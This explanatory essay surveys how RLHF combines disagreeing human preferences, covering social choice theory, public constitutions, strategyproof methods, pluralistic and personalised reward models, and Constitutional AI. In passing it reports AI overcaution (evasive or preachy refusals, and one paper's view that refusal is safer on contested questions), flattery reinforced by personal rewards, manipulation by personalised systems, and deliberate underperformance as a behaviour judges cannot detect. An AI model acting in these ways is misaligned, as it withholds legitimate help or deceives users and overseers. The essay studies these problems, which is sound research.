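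Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build models for narrower groups. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. Sen's conflict also depends on people wanting to control each other's reading. A chatbot that lets users settle private matters for themselves may override a unanimous preference of this kind, but users have little reason to complain when that preference is about someone else's conversations.

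### Where elections and reward models differ

Voters in Arrow's theorem submit rankings, so a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. If annotators instead rate each answer from 0 to 10 and the developer averages the ratings, the result can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Averages can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the comparison between two answers depends only on the ratings of those two. But the developer has to assume that one person's 8 means the same as another's. Ordinary RLHF doesn't collect such ratings, since it records only which of two answers an annotator prefers.

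In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) question how closely RLHF resembles an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory usually assumes that each voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, the possible prompts and answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and few annotators see any given one. An election also ends with a winner or a small set of winners, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

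Some properties that theorists require of voting rules therefore don't carry over to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig see no clear equivalent of the rule that an option with a majority of first places should win, because RLHF does not aim to pick one winner. They adapt other properties, such as unanimity. In their version, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the reward model should score the preferred answer higher by more than that margin, even if no annotator has seen either answer. They call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is untenable, since the properties worth having depend on the decision being made.

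This is a good reply to Mishra, but it also makes it harder to treat labels as votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a reward model must generalise from the answers, prompts and annotators in its data to new ones. Even if the annotators are a perfect sample of the public, most of the language model's behaviour will depend on the reward model's predictions of how they would have voted. Dai and Fleisig complain that research on RLHF has focused almost exclusively on making those predictions accurate and has neglected how to combine the views of people who disagree.

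### A constitution from a thousand Americans

There are too many possible answers for people to vote on each one, so one option is to let them vote on principles, which are few enough to put to everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tried this with about 1,000 American adults, a sample broadly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the exercise in 2023. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

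Polis sorts participants into groups whose members tend to vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers favoured statements with high support in both. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agrees with it by the share of the other group that does. Suppose the larger group contains 70% of participants. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller has 72% support overall but scores only 0.27. A statement supported by 60% of each group has 60% support overall but scores 0.36.

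Huang, Siddarth and two colleagues at Anthropic then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for an AI judge. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, including a principle about adapting to people with disabilities.

The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in positive terms instead of refusing to answer.

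Caputo takes the result as a sign that more democratic training is feasible, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits this, since a large group could not easily impose a principle that the other group rejected. But it protects only the groups that Polis detects, so a minority of 3% scattered across both groups could lose every vote.

The comparison shows that public input need not make a model less capable, but it is weaker evidence that the participants got the behaviour they voted for. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The four people who edited the statements also had considerable discretion. Anthropic did not agree to be bound by the vote, and its own staff decided to add a principle on disability rights from the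 exercise to the later constitution for Claude 3. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what the public values, while the company kept the authority to decide.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, a standard that its staff had already written. In February 2025 it said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

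A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80% agreement, participants from more than 50 countries, and a change to the guidelines on political content. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also released the data for other researchers.

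An average of 80% is ambiguous in the same way as the 70 to 30 split over the unpaid loan. It could mean that a fifth of the participants disagreed with nearly all of the Model Spec, which would be a serious problem for a document meant to serve the whole world. Because OpenAI's staff still chose which objections to accept, the survey was more like a public consultation than a vote.

A January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), focused on the form of the feedback. It paired contested prompts with rubrics drawn from a crowd, so that readers can see the values behind people's preferences as well as which answer they preferred. Scores based on the rubrics predicted held-out human rankings and revealed differences in behaviour among the GPT-5 models. Explicit reasons make it easier to check what a crowd wanted, but they don't determine whose reasons should prevail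 when parts of the crowd disagree. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

### Choosing a jury

A representative sample is not always the fairest electorate. If a comment mocks disabled people, for instance, their opinion of it may deserve more weight than their share of the population would give it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that lets a designer set that weight (*Jury Learning*, 2022). They worked on classifiers, such as those that detect abusive comments, rather than on chatbots.

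The designer specifies how many seats on a jury go to people with each set of characteristics. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, uses a model trained on the existing labels to predict how each of them would judge a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

Suppose disabled annotators make up 10% of a dataset, and 80% of them find a comment abusive, compared with 30% of the other annotators. Support for removing the comment is 35% across the whole pool, so a classifier trained on that pool would leave it up. On a jury with half its seats reserved for disabled people, support averages 55%, and the verdict changes to removal. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose their own juries, those juries changed 14% of the classifications.

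Every pool of annotators has a composition, even if nobody planned it. Jury learning makes that composition visible, while an ordinary dataset hides it. But jury learning departs from the usual democratic norm of anonymity, under which swapping two voters' ballots wouldn't change the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that norm should apply to AI. The designer who allots the seats also has a great deal of power, so if the jury is to have authority over the developer, somebody else should choose the jurors. The jurors never see the new comment, so the verdict is only as good as the predictions of what they would have said.

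### What an annotator gains by exaggerating

Once labels count as votes, annotators have a reason to vote tactically. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted. If the developer used the median instead, she would gain nothing by lying, because the median is 6 either way.

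Annotators can also gain by answering comparisons dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which each of two annotators cares about one feature of an answer. Suppose the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer X contains half a unit of each, while answer Y contains three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, total satisfaction is 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so a method that maximises the total chooses X. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, by favouring colder answers in her comparisons. X then appears to be worth nothing to her, its total drops to 0.5, and the method chooses Y. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to zero.

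Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, she claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The example depends on her being able to report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, which a developer could prevent by limiting each annotator's influence.

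A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, but requiring this can greatly reduce how well the result satisfies annotators overall. A classic theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite severely limits such rules when there are three or more options. Building on it, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof method must in effect follow one annotator, choose between the same two answers every time, or pick at random among procedures of these kinds. In the worst case with k annotators, such a method delivers at most 1/k of the satisfaction that the best policy would, or a fortieth for a team of 40 like InstructGPT's. That case is extreme, since the method follows one annotator whose favourite answer is nearly worthless to everyone else.

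They therefore settle for a method that leaves only a small gain from lying, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes a person's choices most probable.) The method has four steps:

1. From each annotator's comparisons, estimate how much she values each feature of an answer.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across annotators.
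4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable values within the margins.

The median limits exaggeration, as it did with the ratings. With d features and n comparisons from each annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided her comparisons cover the range of things the model might do.

The method needs a lot of data from each person. The guaranteed limit on its shortfall from the best policy has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). More annotators (k) reduce the first part and increase the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each (n), and so eight times as many in total. This suits a small staff of contractors better than a public vote like the Polis exercise, in which participants cast about 38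 votes each.

The guarantees also rest on strong assumptions. One is that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others, so that making an answer blunter never makes it less warm. Another is that the median preference approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. This is reasonable if opinions spread evenly around the middle, but not if they are lopsided. If 70% of people value a feature at +1 and 30% at −5, the median is +1 and the average is −0.8, however many people the developer asks. The median then favours a feature that lowers average satisfaction, which is the method's own measure of success.

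Dai and Fleisig think tactical voting is less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a set of scores. Contractors who see only a few comparisons and never learn how the developer uses them would struggle to manipulate a model. But proponents of treating feedback as a vote want developers to publish the rule they use to combine feedback and to include people with a stake in the outcome. Both changes make manipulation easier, and Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on voters' ignorance to prevent it.

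*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler rules and sets aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy comparisons. In one, people vote separately on each choice the model will face. The rule counts only which side they take, not how strongly they feel, so exaggerating gains them nothing. In another, the developer picks a participant at random and gives the model her preferences. Participants have no reason to lie, since their answers matter only if they are chosen. Both rules are strategyproof, but they discard the information that allowed averaged ratings to meet Arrow's conditions. Under a majority vote on each choice, 51 people with a faint preference for blunt advice would defeat 49 who found it cruel.

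## The case against one shared reward

In that last vote, 49 people get advice they find cruel because the rule has to produce a single winner. A town can have only one mayor, but a chatbot answers its users separately, so it could be blunt with one and gentle with another. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent people's disagreements instead of averaging them away, therefore object to the developer's decision, made before any vote, to use one score for everyone.

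### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims that a developer might have.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large numbers of people would agree with it. The model would answer the question about the brother and his unpaid loan by setting out the case for confronting him, for waiting and for forgiving the debt. Earlier systems did this by merging the outputs of several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to do it alone. Somebody still has to decide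 which answers are reasonable, and including too many gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones.

A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion, a political philosophy or one user's tastes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerability. The model has to represent the perspective faithfully, which is harder than changing its answer. A model told to reply as a member of some group may fall back on a stereotype.

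A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of the population would recommend patience, 30% of the model's replies will recommend it. This suits a researcher piloting a survey better than a user who wants advice, because the user gets an opinion drawn at random, and a harmful view that many people hold will come up often. A good overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one that chooses an answer 80% of the time and another that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%.

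The aims can conflict. An Overton model always mentions a reasonable view that 10% of people hold, while a distributional model gives that view one time in ten. Ordinary training may also work against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers to survey questions were from Americans' spread of answers, with 0 as a perfect match. For Google's Gemma model, the distance rose from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after. It also rose for most of the other models they tested, although all of them are now old, and their alignment included more than preference training.

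### What each policy gives up

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Suppose users divide the same way, and each is satisfied only by the kind they prefer.

| Policy | Direct group satisfied | Cautious group satisfied | All users satisfied |
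|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Answer directly 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each user the kind she prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that doesn't know who is asking satisfies the most people, 60%, by always answering directly, but the same 40% lose every time. The 60/40 mixture satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. That is eight points lower, but the model's answers mirror the population and nobody always loses. The coin toss satisfies 50% and does as well as possible for whichever group is satisfied less often.

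The last policy avoids the choice only if the model can tell which type of user it is answering, and it may not have that information. If it guesses each user's type correctly 55% of the time, it satisfies 55% of users, and the developer would do better to have it answer everyone directly. The table also leaves out how much users care about their preferences. If caveats matter more than one and a half times as much to the cautious group as directness does to the others, always being cautious produces the most total satisfaction. If both groups would accept a direct first sentence followed by the main caveat, that compromise might do better than all the policies in the table that treat users alike.

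### MaxMin-RLHF: serve the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a proof about ordinary RLHF. When a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The proof gives a lower bound on how much worse the resulting language model serves a group than a model trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

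Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is less of an argument against ordinary RLHF in particular than it sounds. When two groups want different answers, no single model can serve both as well as two separate models would. A developer who insists on one model can only choose how to divide the loss. Their own method divides it by the egalitarian rule, which judges a policy by how well the worst-off group does:

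1. Choose a number of groups and give each its own reward model.
2. Put each annotator in the group whose reward model makes her recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on its members' comparisons, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's current answers the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drift, and return to step 4.

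In a small test, the team trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority, who supplied 80% of the preferences, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a favourable case because these two preferences are easy to satisfy together.

In a larger test, on a seven-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's, against 55.1% and 45.1% for ordinary RLHF trained on the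 ten-to-one data. But Chakraborty and colleagues used evenly divided annotators to learn the groups for MaxMin-RLHF, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF on evenly divided data, which scored 56% and 52%. On two other pairs of groups, the gains over that baseline were below three points. With 50 test prompts and GPT-4 as both annotator and judge, these results are slight evidence that MaxMin-RLHF would make real minorities better off.

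Step 4 also has a technical problem. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but that group would never count as the worst off. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) avoids this by trying to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone minus the reward it gets from the shared model. Both rewards are on the same group's scale, so the extra 100 cancels. With simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

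Under either measure, a group's size does not affect its claim. This protects minorities, but it also means a handful of very hard-to-please users could determine what everyone else gets.

### Pairwise calibration: match the annotators' split

Sorting annotators into groups assumes that people who agree on one question will agree on others. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do not use groups, noting that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They train a set of reward functions and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the loan example, functions with 70% of the weight should favour confronting the brother and the rest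 should favour patience. The same functions can divide differently on the next prompt, so no function has to represent a type of person.

The set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that to bring the average squared error down to ε, a developer needs a number of functions roughly proportional to 1/ε. The arithmetic is like that of opinion polling. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five annotators would bring it to 0.01, a typical miss of about ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so in practice they build an approximate one piece by piece:

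1. Show each pair of answers to several annotators and keep the percentages, where most developers keep only the majority's verdict.
2. Train one reward model to match the percentages.
3. Measure how far its predictions miss on each pair.
4. Train another reward model on those misses, add it to the set and recalculate the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error on unseen comparisons stops falling.
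6. Train a separate language model on each reward function.

The developer can then show users several of these models' answers, let each user pick the model that suits her, or choose a model at random according to the weights. These options correspond to Sorensen's three aims.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with machine-generated scores. Sets of two to four reward models matched the annotators' percentages better than any single deterministic reward model could, and the improvement tapered off at about six models. But this benchmark uses only which answer a reward model ranks higher. When annotators split 70 to 30, a single ranking predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.09. The score gap in an ordinary reward model preserves the 70%, which is lost only when the language model is trained with a small β. Halpern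 and colleagues checked that the reward models ranked sampled answers differently, but they did not train several language models to test whether those would preserve the split.

They also worry that one of the functions in the set could reflect views that nearly everyone rejects. They prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population. That is a sensible precaution, but it means not using the method on many of the questions people disagree about most.

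### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A developer can't learn what types of people there are from a calibrated set, because very different populations can produce the same percentages. Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose half of all users like bluntness, the other half dislike it equally strongly, and the developer asks each user to compare one pair of answers. If a user from the first half picks answer A with probability p, a user from the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. The overall result is 50% on every pair. The developer would see the same result if nobody cared about bluntness, and asking more users to compare one pair each wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

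Adding a third answer lets the developer distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the users score a blunt answer 2, a balanced one 0 and a gentle one −2, while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, 44% of users pick the blunt answer, 44% the gentle one and 12% the balanced one. Indifferent users would pick each a third of the time.

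The general theorem comes from econometrics. Given unlimited users who each choose once from three or more answers, one can recover the whole distribution of tastes if four conditions hold. Each person's score for an answer must be a weighted sum of the answer's known features, those features must vary enough, extreme tastes must be rare enough, and the answers people see must not depend on their tastes. Real reward models are more complicated than weighted sums, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the question of extending the theorem to them.

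Another solution is to have each person compare many pairs of answers and keep her choices together. Someone who picks the blunter answer nine times out of ten is clearly not indifferent. MaxMin-RLHF uses such records to sort annotators into groups. But the number of varied comparisons needed to fully determine one person's tastes grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. InstructGPT's rankings already covered more than two answers at a time, but OpenAI broke them into pairs.

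Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Moving from two-way to three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Accuracy reached 71% to 77% when the true personalities were known during training, so the third option closed only part of the gap. A three-way choice also contains more information than a two-way one, and the test does not separate that advantage from the one in the theorem.

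### A reward model for each person

A personal reward model scores an answer based on the user as well as the prompt. In a common design, the score has a shared part, learned from everyone, and a personal part. The shared part covers what nearly all users want, such as a reply that addresses the question. The personal part depends on a short list of numbers summarising the user's tastes. Suppose the shared part is 1 for a direct answer and 0.8 for a cautious one, and the personal part adds the user's number for caution to the cautious answer's score. A user whose number is 1 gets the cautious answer, which scores 1.8, and a user whose number is −1 gets the direct one.

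During training, the developer adjusts both parts and every user's numbers until the scores predict each user's choices. For a new user, the system estimates the numbers from a few choices or from past conversations, and updates them as she keeps using it. The developer can then use her scores to select among possible answers, or to train a small add-on to the language model for her. It is cheaper for the developer to skip the reward model and describe her preferences in the prompt.

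Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since LaMP does not test personal reward models. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual annotators will rate a text, using 46 datasets. The algorithms did worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. On a scale from 0 to 10, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 2.5 to the average squared error. Predictions were not significantly better for annotators who had rated more texts.

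These algorithms predict ratings and are not reward models. A person with unusual opinions may still do better with a personal prediction than with a shared one. But the people who would gain most from personalisation seem to be the hardest to predict, and good average accuracy could hide this.

### Gârbacea's argument and her limits on it

Gârbacea argues that developers should personalise anyway, because a reward averaged over many people fits a user who may not exist. An engineer fixing live software and a student learning to program want different explanations of the same error, and neither is wrong. The mismatches also accumulate. If users split 60/40 independently on formality, detail and tone, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits 0.6³, or about 22%, of its users.

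She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. If we ignore the costs of running the system and collecting the data, this is plausible for tone and length, which mostly affect the reader. It is less plausible when an answer affects other people. She also considers the objection that hundreds of millions of users already seem satisfied, and replies that they have never had a personalised model to compare. That may be true, but developers could test whether users prefer a personalised model by offering them both kinds.

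She proposes personalisation within bounds. Developers could freely personalise style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. Personalisation on value-laden or sensitive topics, or for vulnerable users, would require safeguards, including a profile that users can inspect, correct and delete. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people would stay the same for everyone.

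The 60/40 example shows how hard these bounds are to draw. Caveats in a recipe are a matter of taste, but caveats about a drug dose may be safety-critical. If a user has chosen the direct answer to twenty questions about cooking, a system that treats directness as a matter of style might also remove warnings from its medical answers, even though she never asked for that.

### Flattery, filter bubbles and shared rules

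A reward model trained on one person's approval will learn whatever she approves of, which may include praise. If she favours answers that admire her business plan, personal training will reinforce that preference, while pooled training would dilute it with the choices of annotators who have no stake in the plan. Pooling does not protect against kinds of flattery that nearly everyone enjoys. Her choices may also change from day to day, so personal training could reinforce a passing mood as if it were a lasting preference.

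Gârbacea takes the related danger of filter bubbles seriously. A chatbot selects, summarises and interprets information, so it has more opportunities than a news feed to confirm what a user already thinks. A user whose current preferences are always satisfied may never have a reason to revise them. Gârbacea would require personalised systems to show users a diversity of views, and she expects many users to want this. She also sees an opposite danger in shared models. She cites Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), who found that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. That finding is a reason to worry about current models, but it does not establish that averaged rewards caused the change.

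Manipulation is a harder problem for Gârbacea. A system that knows which arguments persuade a user can use them on that user, and can gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable while appearing to serve them. The user's profile may also reveal their politics or health. Gârbacea replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This uses the word too broadly, because manipulation works best when users don't notice it, and they can usually tell when an answer is too blunt for them. Her proposals for independent audits and for testers who try to provoke harmful adaptations address the problem more directly.

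Audits are harder, though, when every user has a slightly different model. Shared safety rules would give auditors something fixed to check, but including those rules in the shared part of the score is not enough. If the shared part subtracts 5 from a dangerous answer and one user's personal part adds 6, the dangerous answer can still score highest. The rules have to filter out dangerous answers regardless of their personal scores. Someone must then write one set of rules for people who disagree about what is dangerous. Gârbacea wants a transparent process that people can contest, much as legal systems make binding rules for citizens with different values, but she does not say who should make the final decision.

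## The case for AI feedback guided by written principles

Someone has to write the shared safety rules that Gârbacea wants, and a person or an AI then has to apply them to a vast number of answers. One proposal is for people to write the principles in ordinary language and for an AI judge to use them to compare answers.

The most obvious argument for AI feedback is cost. Coyne notes that AI rankings are much cheaper than human ones and easier to produce in bulk. They also save time when a developer changes its priorities. If OpenAI had wanted to retrain InstructGPT to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, its annotators would have had to label the training data again. A developer with an AI judge can edit the principle and rerun the judge. The judge should also be more consistent than forty contractors with different ideas of harm.

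Another argument concerns annotators' well-being. People who label harmful material or try to provoke it may see toxic and disturbing text for long periods, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls the effects on their mental health a serious ethical problem.

Written principles also let outsiders see which values the developer chose and object to particular ones, since anyone can read a list of sixteen sentences. Companies often keep their tens of thousands of labels private, and even when the labels are public, nobody can read them all and summarize the values they reflect. Anthropic's researchers chose the word "constitutional" partly to make the point that a developer always trains on some set of principles, even if it never writes them down.

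### One prompt through Constitutional AI

The details of the method that Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* in 2022 are now mostly of historical interest, but later versions keep its basic division of labour. The method began with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, this model recommended going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy and batteries.

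The researchers then had the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. They drew one set of instructions at random from the 16 pairs they had written. Each pair had one instruction to critique the answer for some kind of harm and another to revise it. The model wrote in its critique that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. In its revision, it called stealing unethical and suggested food banks and assistance programmes.

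They repeated this three more times, drawing a new pair each time. The second critique described the answer as perfect. The third faulted it for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it already did. The fourth, evidently prompted by a principle about young children, said that talk of illegality might be too intense for them, and the final revision left it out. As in this example, the first revision usually removed most of the harm, later ones made small changes, and the critiques were often inaccurate. Large models did nearly as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but that reason is weak if the critiques are often wrong.

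The team put 182,831 prompts through this process. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful.

The fine-tuned model next wrote two new answers to each prompt. Suppose that for the grocery prompt, answer A is a curt refusal and answer B explains who gets hurt by theft and mentions food banks. A separate pretrained model, acting as the judge, received the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. One of these principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The input ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities that the judge would continue with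 A or with B. If the logarithms of those probabilities were −1.6 for A and −0.4 for B, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one would give B 77%. The researchers would then train the reward model towards 77% for B, instead of the 100% that an all-or-nothing label would assign. They found that graded labels like this worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

From there, the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with the fine-tuned model as the starting point.

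In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before it answered. It usually named a winner by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.41. The judge's reasoning still determined which answer won, but the researchers' limit largely determined the size of the score gap.

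### What the 2022 experiment found

Crowdworkers who compared the resulting models in conversation judged the ones trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. The new models also almost never gave evasive answers. When asked for the best career path for a woman, an earlier model trained on crowdworkers' harm labels replied that it was unable to respond. The new one recommended any career she was passionate about and named several fields.

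The comparison was uneven, though. The researchers told the crowdworkers who ran these tests to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers whose labels had trained the older model never received that instruction and had often rewarded evasion. The older model therefore lost partly because the standard had changed. The experiment is good evidence that a short list of principles can replace human labels for harm, but it doesn't show that an AI judge does better than people who have the same instructions. Later studies have tested that more directly.

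Too much training produced models that scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any hostile prompt. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve, although they judged this only by reading samples. With human labels, the same fix would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling. But the researchers admit that a developer with bad aims can edit the principles just as easily, and they also worry that developers who need less human feedback will release models that few people have observed.

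People still supplied much of the training data. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so about 43% of its comparisons came from crowdworkers. The initial helpful model had also been trained on crowdworkers' labels, and researchers wrote worked examples for the judge. The project only partly fulfilled the hope of sparing people unpleasant work, since it relied on prompts from crowdworkers whose job had been to draw out harmful answers.

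### How an AI judge labels an answer

A judge today may be a far more capable model than the one Anthropic used in 2022, but its input has the same main parts: the conversation, one or more answers, a principle or rubric, and often a few worked examples. If the developer wants a comparison, it should ask twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Suppose the judge gives the blunt answer about the brother's loan an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The developer records the average, 70%. If the developer had asked only for a verdict, the judge would have picked the blunt answer both times, and the developer would have recorded 100%.

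When a judge reasons before answering, its probability depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, so the developer can have it reason several times and average the probabilities. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2022 with five samples per question and got a small gain in accuracy.

The 70% from an AI judge measures one model's uncertainty, not how many annotators out of 100 preferred an answer. The 2022 researchers found their judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the answers it favoured with 70% confidence were correct about 70% of the time. But Anthropic's researchers had chosen the correct answers on that test, so a judge could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still be 99% sure about a question that divides the public in half.

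Developers have also moved towards scoring each principle separately. Constitutional AI used one randomly drawn principle for each comparison, so every principle had to be broad enough to cover most of what people want from an answer. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposed training a separate reward model for each principle. This makes narrow principles an advantage, because the developer can adjust each one separately, as with Sparrow's rules.

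### Claude's constitution as 329 criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the whole of Claude's January 2026 constitution. They are academics and safety researchers outside Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.7 break the document into criteria that a judge could score. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition of one behaviour, a scale with every level described, and notes for the judge.

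Much of the work was making the criteria narrow enough. The researchers replaced an early criterion for political balance with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, to distinguish answers that argue both sides from answers that argue neither. For a similar reason, they used separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft. They also dropped behaviours that nobody could detect in a single answer, such as deliberately underperforming.

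For most criteria, the judge reads one answer, writes out its reasons and then gives a level on the scale. One answer isn't enough to judge flattery, because praise for a poem may be sincere. The researchers therefore remove the user's opinion of the poem from the prompt, get a new answer, and have the judge score how much the two answers differ in substance.
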